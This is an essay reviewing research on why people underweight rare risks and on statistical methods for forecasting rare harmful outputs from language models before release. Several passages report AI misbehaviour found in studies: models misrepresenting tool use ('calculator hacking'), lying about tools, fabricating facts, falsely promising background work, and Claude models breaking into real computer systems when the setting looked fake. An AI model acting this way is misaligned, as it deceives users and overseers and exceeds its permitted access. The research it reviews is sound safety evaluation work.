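| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 48 of 69 (70%) |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for sure | 1 of 22 (5%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
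| A 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 23 of 34 (68%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Merely listing the rare outcome changed choices by about 50 to 60 percentage points. The groups were small and the choices hypothetical, but few other remedies have produced an effect this large.

About half the students drew symbols and learned the payoffs afterwards. This made no detectable difference to their choices, which is evidence against the idea that people take rare outcomes more seriously when they learn the payoffs last.

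A release report could use the same remedy by listing serious harms that testing did not find as well as those it did. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it could make a committee too cautious. The students reacted about as strongly to an unseen 2.5% outcome as to an unseen 10% one, so they may have responded to the possibility of the outcome rather than its probability. If a committee did the same, a long list of far-fetched harms would make any model look dangerous. Adding an upper limit on how often each harm occurs, such as "not seen in 10,000 outputs, so probably below 3 in 10,000", might prevent this.

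People also infer from labels what can't happen. Hadar and Fox describe an earlier experiment by Erev and colleagues in which people chose between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4. Without labels, 28% chose the sure 3. When the buttons were labeled "3" and "4 or 0", 60% did, presumably because they took the label "3" to mean that the button never paid anything else. A report that listed the dangers of releasing a model but none of withholding it might likewise lead readers to think withholding is perfectly safe.

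### Stating the odds and then showing results

Someone who reads a model's failure rate before using it has both a description of the risk and experience with the model. Erev describes an experiment that shows how quickly experience can outweigh a description. People read an exact description of two options, a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and then chose between them 25 times. They saw no results in the first five rounds, but saw the results of both options in every round after that.

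People chose the gamble 49% of the time before any feedback and 65% of the time after five rounds of it. Erev calls this a reversal of their initial preference, although that preference was slight. About 77% of people would have seen no loss of 20 in those five rounds, so they saw the gamble lose nothing while the other option kept losing 1. They already knew the odds, so these results gave them no reason to change their minds.

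The effect extends beyond rare losses. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis of 14 well-known patterns in how people choose from descriptions. Most of these patterns disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices with feedback. Hertwig and Wulff also note that a description has less influence when the task is complicated. A long technical report might therefore lose its influence faster than one clear number.

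A company that publishes a model's failure rate at launch shouldn't expect its staff to still use that figure months later. It could show them the rate again whenever they are about to give the model more access. This is untested, and repetition alone may not be enough, because in the analysis of 14 patterns, feedback had a large effect even when people could rely on a complete description.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

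*The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested warnings about a harm as rare as the one in the opening example. People chose 100 times between a sure 10 cents and a gamble that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning with the exact odds before they started. Others read it after 50 choices and learned that the odds had been the same all along.

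By the second half, everyone knew the odds and had made 50 choices, but the order in which they had learned things still affected their behavior. In the second of the paper's five studies, 67 participants saw the results of both options. Those warned late gambled 80% of the time in the second half, compared with 53% for those warned early.

In the first study, 62 people saw only the result of the option they picked. The late group gambled 19 percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

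In both studies, the researchers excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss. These exclusions could have distorted the comparison, because frequent gamblers were more likely to see the loss. The third study avoided this problem by revealing any loss only at the end. Its 46 participants gambled 71% of the time after a late warning and 46% after an early one.

Barron and colleagues estimate that habit accounted for only 10% to 30% of the difference. People who had not yet read the warning mostly gambled in the first half, and people tended to repeat their recent choices, but this effect faded quickly. The rest of the difference came from the early warning influencing people's choices more than the late one did.

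The early warning made people more cautious but did not necessarily improve their choices. The gamble paid about 11.5 cents on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings should have taken it every time. An AI company may have better reasons for caution, because the people harmed by a dangerous output may gain nothing from the model.

Something similar seems to have happened with cisapride, a drug for stomach problems. Barron and colleagues cite a study of its use before and after US regulators ordered a prominent safety warning in 1995. Use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. The study was observational, and repeat users may have had a good reason to continue if the drug had already helped them.

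For AI, these results suggest telling staff and users about known risks before they start using a model. If a company discovers a risk later, existing users may respond less to a warning than new users do. The company could try to interrupt their habit by switching off the affected feature and asking them to choose again. This is untested, and it might not help much, because habit had only a small effect in these experiments.

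Even early warnings can backfire. According to Hertwig and Wulff, people may do the opposite of what a warning advises if they feel it threatens their freedom. A warning can also make risky behaviour seem normal by mentioning how common it is. For example, a notice that most engineers accept the model's code without reading it might lead the rest to stop reading it too.

### Summaries that usually show zero

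Yechiam, Rakow and Newell found that repeated summaries of past outcomes can increase risk taking when the hazard is rare. Regular summaries may therefore be a poor way to remind people of harms they haven't seen themselves.

One possible reason is that most short summaries of a rare hazard contain no accidents. Suppose a team uses a model for 100 tasks a month, and 1 task in 1,000 goes badly wrong. About 90% of the team's monthly reports will show no incidents, so a manager who reads them all will see about eleven reassuring reports a year and perhaps one alarming one.

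A monthly incident rate could therefore make the manager more complacent than no report. The risk is smaller if the company pools incidents across teams. With 200 teams like this one, it would have about 20 incidents a month and almost never report zero.

A small team with no other teams to pool reports with could report a running total of incidents, which never returns to zero after an incident. The team would still have a 30% chance of going a whole year without an incident. Neither pooled reports nor running totals seem to have been tested with AI incidents.

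### Simulating the harm

A simulation can show people harms that they might never see in their own work. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) tested one with 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists in Germany, all of whom prescribed strong opioids for long-term pain not caused by cancer, although there is little evidence that this works.

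The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to read a fact box, which listed the benefits and harms per 100 patients. The others used an interactive simulation that showed how the same benefits and harms developed over 12 months.

Both formats improved physicians' estimates of the benefits and harms by about the same amount. But nine months later, physicians who had used the simulation reported lower rates of opioid prescriptions. They had also increased their use of non-drug treatments more than the other group had.

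*Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* reports a similar trial with 300 German pharmacists. Those who read the fact box estimated the benefits and harms more accurately, but those who used the simulation changed their advice to patients more.

These trials suggest that people can act differently on a risk without estimating it more accurately. But the physicians reported their own prescriptions, and nearly 30% did not complete the follow-up. The harms also included dizziness and constipation, which are not rare. A simulation may therefore change professionals' behaviour, but the trials don't show that it corrects underweighting of rare events.

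Simulations can also encourage risk taking. Hertwig and Wulff describe an experiment in which people divided money between a safe fund and a risky one. Those who drew possible returns from a simulation estimated the chance of a loss more accurately than people who read a description, but put more money into the risky fund.

Hertwig and Wulff also describe a game that taught people the odds of winning the South African lottery, which are about 1 in 10 million, similar to rolling nine sixes with nine dice. People who play it learn how unlikely a win is by failing to get one. A realistic simulation of a rare harm could have the same effect, because someone who clicked through 100 simulated outputs from a model that produces a harmful one on average once in 1,000 would usually see nothing wrong.

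To make sure a release committee sees the harm, a company could simulate a million requests at high speed. A counter would show about 1,000 harmful outputs, and committee members could stop to read a few of them in full. The company should pick these at random, because the worst ones would mislead members about what a typical harmful output is like.

This proposal is untested and could make the committee too cautious. Members who read ten harmful outputs and no harmless ones might act as if harm were common, even with the correct rate on the screen. The outputs might also affect members less after they have reviewed many models. Hertwig and Wulff note that repeated exposure weakens even graphic tobacco warnings.

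### Small costs for every risky choice

A company could make the risky choice slightly unpleasant every time, instead of correcting people's view of a rare harm. Many cars do this with a chime that sounds until everyone has fastened their seat belt.

A small penalty for every violation should have a more lasting effect than a large, rare one. When fines are rare, most people who break a rule will not be fined, and if they learn from that experience, the threat will lose its force. People who have only read about the penalties may fear the large, rare one more. Erev cites a hypothetical choice in which 80% of people preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, which seems to favour severe fines for a few offenders.

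Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, found that taxing reckless behavior can work, but that the tax can also be too high. In their second experiment, a higher tax increased the rate of 20-point losses. The first experiment, with 85 people, also included rounds without a tax.

It used the same two risky options, one with a 3% chance of losing 20 points and the other with a 6% chance, but the safe option had a 45% chance of giving 3 points and otherwise gave nothing.

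| Tax on the moderately risky option | Chose safe | Chose moderately risky | Chose riskiest | Expected rate of 20-point losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |

The lower tax moved people from the moderately risky option to the safe one. The higher tax moved slightly more people to the safe option, but it also moved many to the riskiest one. Large losses under the higher tax were about as common as with no tax.

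The two taxes had different effects because a different option looked better in an ordinary round under each one. With the lower tax, the moderately risky option usually paid 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.5 from the riskiest option. With the higher tax, the moderately risky option usually paid 1.2, so the riskiest looked better in almost every round.

Making the safe option more attractive did not solve the problem. In one version of the second experiment, the safe option always paid 1.35 points, far more than either risky option paid on average. After the first 25 rounds, large losses were still more common with the higher tax (2.3%) than with the lower one (1.9%).

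An AI company could apply this by requiring a short check whenever staff use a model's code, instead of threatening to punish whoever causes a rare disaster. If the check took too long, staff might turn to an unapproved model on a private account, which could be more dangerous, so the company could try to block that route first. Yakobi and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants clicked buttons for points, so it isn't clear how large a burden staff would tolerate.

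### Warnings about AI errors

Researchers have tested warnings with people who use AI advice, but only with common errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples by the colour of most of their cells. A fictitious AI diagnosed each of the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

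Each of the 175 students in the first experiment read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read or received | While the AI gave advice | After it was switched off |
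|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second, it barely helped while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning did better than those who had received advice without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped at that stage, because only the people without a warning did significantly worse than those who had never had AI advice. That is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two groups that had advice would have been.

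The first experiment provides some support for publishing failure rates instead of success rates, for example "0.1% harmful" instead of "99.9% safe", but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group without information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

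In this experiment, students' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also didn't match how they used its advice. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate, averaging 22% when the true rate was 17%, but they followed its bad advice most often. A company that surveyed these students would conclude that they understood the AI's limits and didn't need a warning.

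A warning that works for an AI that is wrong one time in six might not work for a model that is harmful one time in 1,000. People in these experiments could also check each diagnosis against the sample next to it. A warning may be much less useful to someone who can't tell whether the advice is wrong.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for much of the advice to be bad.

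One group saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A second group saw it with highlights on the words the model had generated with low confidence. A third group received an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows how people responded on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Change to the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
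|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did not do so for the jars. People who saw highlighting or had to work out the answer rejected more bad advice. They also seemed to follow less good advice, but that drop could be due to chance. None of the changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

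The disclaimer is easy to add, but its effect may not last. Each participant read only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, users will see the disclaimer on 999 harmless answers for every harmful one.

Even an effective warning could do more harm than good when bad advice is very rare. Suppose a model gives bad advice once in 1,000 answers, and its users react to highlighting as the people in this experiment did. For every 1,000 answers, they would reject about 140 more good ones and 0.18 more bad ones. The highlighting would be worthwhile only if the harm from following a bad answer were at least about 780 times the benefit from following a good one.

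## Can statistical estimates replace impressions from samples?

A company must know a model's failure rate to include it in a warning or a simulation, but a test that finds no harmful outputs gives only an upper limit. After 1,000 harmless outputs, the true rate could be 1 in 400 or 1 in 10 million. Someone has to judge how much the absence of harm means, and can make the same errors that people make when they learn from samples.

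Several research teams have tried to replace people's judgements from small samples with numerical estimates. Their methods work because they can use more information about a model than a count of its harmful outputs. For example, anyone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can calculate how likely it was to write a particular dangerous sentence, even if the sentence never appeared.

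### Extending a line to deployment scale

The riskiest prompt among a million is probably much riskier than the riskiest among a thousand. The method of Jones and colleagues forecasts how much riskier, using only the thousand. It has five steps:

1. Measure the harm probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score above each of them.
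4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, where n is the number of prompts expected after release. Convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

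Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has a harm probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a harm probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The score, which is −ln(−ln p) for a harm probability p, rises from −2.63 to −2.22. If it keeps rising by 0.41 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would score −1.41, which is a harm probability of about 1.7%, or about once in 60 attempts. A tester who sent 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly see no harm.

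The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the second figure in the example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would fall to about 1 in 3,000, fifty times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of these tests, p was the probability that a Claude model would write one particular sentence containing the information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

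Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write red-teaming prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts improved this choice only modestly. Choices based on them were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

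A forecast for the riskiest prompt doesn't give the total risk. If the prompts have harm probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

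### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

The line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low if a rare, riskier kind appears only after release. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no way of fitting the line will fix this.

A test of the forecast used real messages, marked as toxic, that users had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

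That is worse than the 34% in the earlier tests, and the prompts may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a substance from the same instructions, so a small test was unlikely to miss an entire kind of prompt. Real messages are more varied, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss one.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract it made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also made the worst leaks far less likely, by about as much as training directly against leaks did.

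A model can also become more predictable by getting worse, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that it is safe. The retraining therefore needed a safeguard. In a version without one, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply to a prompt, because the probability of one dangerous sentence leaves out all the other ways of saying the same thing. They use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They alter the model so that harmful replies become more common, sample from the altered version, and then correct the estimate for the alteration.

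The correction gives each harmful reply a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it (P) divided by the probability that the altered model would (Q). With k sampled replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ hᵢPᵢ/Qᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if a judge labels reply i harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in five. If every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model will contain about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is

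(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. This is good evidence that their method works for harms that ordinary sampling can find. But they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which would miss a 1-in-10,000 harm 37% of the time, and they left out requests for which those replies contained no harm. The comparison therefore can't confirm their much lower estimates, such as 1 in 8 million for one question.

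In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on events as rare as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether certain words appeared. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Each estimate took only 128 samples once the altered model was ready. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

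They also explain how importance sampling can fail. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, most samples will miss it. In this example, the original model is harmful once in 10,000 tries, but half the harm is of a kind that the alteration makes less common:

| Kind of harmful reply | Probability from the original model | Probability from the altered model | Weight |
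|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.00025 |
| B | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

About 99.5% of samples of 500 contain no reply of kind B. These give estimates of around 5 in 100,000, half the true figure. In nearly all the others, a single reply of kind B adds 5/500, or 1%, making the estimate about 100 times too high. The method is right on average, but almost everyone who uses it here will underestimate the risk, just as most testers with small ordinary samples do. They may also be more confident than those testers, because they have seen about 100 harmful replies.

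In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They start many replies at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy some of the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They also adjust how much each reply counts, so that if one partial reply becomes ten, each copy counts a tenth as much. A poor choice of which replies to copy makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

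Both approaches require access to a model's internals, so outside evaluators would need the developer's help to use them on a closed model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This risk is serious when testing an agent that can delete files, though minor when the failures are rude replies in a closed laboratory.

### Replaying real conversations

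All these estimates depend on which prompts are tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes its prompts from real use. The researchers randomly pick conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader labels the replies, and the share with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies so the researchers can check the forecast's accuracy.

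OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
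|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect reproduction, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

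In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

However, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it had no advantage on the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it did better for 8, but nobody knows before release which kinds those will be.

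Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional tests.

The method is much less useful for very rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Liu and colleagues say ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour at that limit could occur about 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For failures that rare, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does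 with replies.

### Errors that more sampling won't remove

More computing power can reduce random error, but not the error that comes from old prompts differing from new ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rates in real use, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as falsely promising to work in the background. The old conversations contained little agentic work.

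Automatic judges can greatly overestimate the rate of rare harms. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, and a judge catches every harmful reply but also wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000. It will report about 11 harmful replies per 100,000, which is 11 times the true rate. A judge that missed a third of the harmful replies but flagged no harmless ones would underestimate the rate by only a third.

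False alarms can be especially damaging in importance sampling. In the example with 500 replies and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a harmless reply is slightly more likely to come from the original model than from the altered one, so its weight averages about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one such reply, the error adds about 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, to the estimate, which becomes about 26 times the true rate.

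A check after release won't necessarily expose a bad grader. OpenAI uses the same grader for the forecast and the check, so both will omit any kind of deception the grader misses. The two figures could agree closely and both be far too low.

The calculations also usually assume that outputs are independent. In an audit of about 700,000 real messages, Williams and colleagues expected to catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of them, or about 1 in 35,000. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and they assumed the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. If some messages were related, and the sample were therefore equivalent to only 500,000 independent messages, the lowest rate they could expect to catch would be about 1 in 25,000. If the misbehaviour occurred only in one company's unusual workflow, the sample might not contain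 it at all.

Researchers can't extrapolate the rate of a failure they haven't thought to measure. Replaying old conversations with a new model helps, because auditors can search its replies for anything strange. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But this is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. Old conversations may also never put a new model in the situations where its new abilities matter. For example, replaying ordinary chats would probably not have revealed that Claude models would break into real computer systems when a task was impossible and the setting looked fake.

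### When a forecast reaches the people who decide

A forecast gives a release committee a description of the risk in place of experience with samples. Instead of considering 1,000 harmless outputs, the committee might read that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce harm once in 60 attempts. In most of the gambling experiments, people who read the odds gave rare outcomes more weight than people who learned about them by sampling. If committees react the same way, a forecast could make them too cautious instead of too relaxed.

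They could also misread it. If the line in that example holds for all prompts, the average harm probability is about 1 in a million, over 10,000 times lower than the figure for the riskiest prompt. A committee that mistook the riskiest prompt's figure for the average would greatly overestimate the harm. It may be safer to report both the riskiest prompt's figure and the number of harmful outputs expected after release.

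Giving a forecast extra weight can be reasonable, though. Suppose the forecast is 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is equally likely to be ten times higher, the same or ten times lower. The average of these rates, per 100,000 outputs, is

(10 + 1 + 0.1) / 3 = 3.7

A committee that cares about expected harm should therefore act as if the risk were nearly four times the forecast. Someone who compared its decision with the forecast would wrongly conclude that the committee had overweighted the risk. If the report gave the likely range as well as the best estimate, the committee could make this adjustment openly.

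Occasional large errors also give people a reason to dismiss a forecast. OpenAI notes that when the simulation predicts a large increase in some misbehaviour, these errors raise doubt about whether the increase is real. A company that wants to release a model may find this doubt convenient. Yet the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was a reassuring one, which people who question only alarming forecasts would have accepted. It predicted that calculator hacking would become less common, but the rate more than tripled.

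OpenAI says it has used the simulations to inform release decisions, but its account doesn't describe how the people involved weighed the figures against their own impressions of a model. People keep forming impressions after release, and they tend to give stated probabilities less weight as they gain experience, even when that experience matches the forecast.

A company could keep a forecast relevant by repeating OpenAI's comparison with real use every month. Managers would then see the forecast next to the rate across hundreds of thousands of messages, instead of relying on their own few hundred. For harms too rare to appear even there, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest harm probability among the prompts received so far. That figure can rise before any harmful output occurs, so managers would see the danger growing while counts of actual harms were still zero. But if it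 rose for months and nothing bad happened, they might learn to ignore it too.
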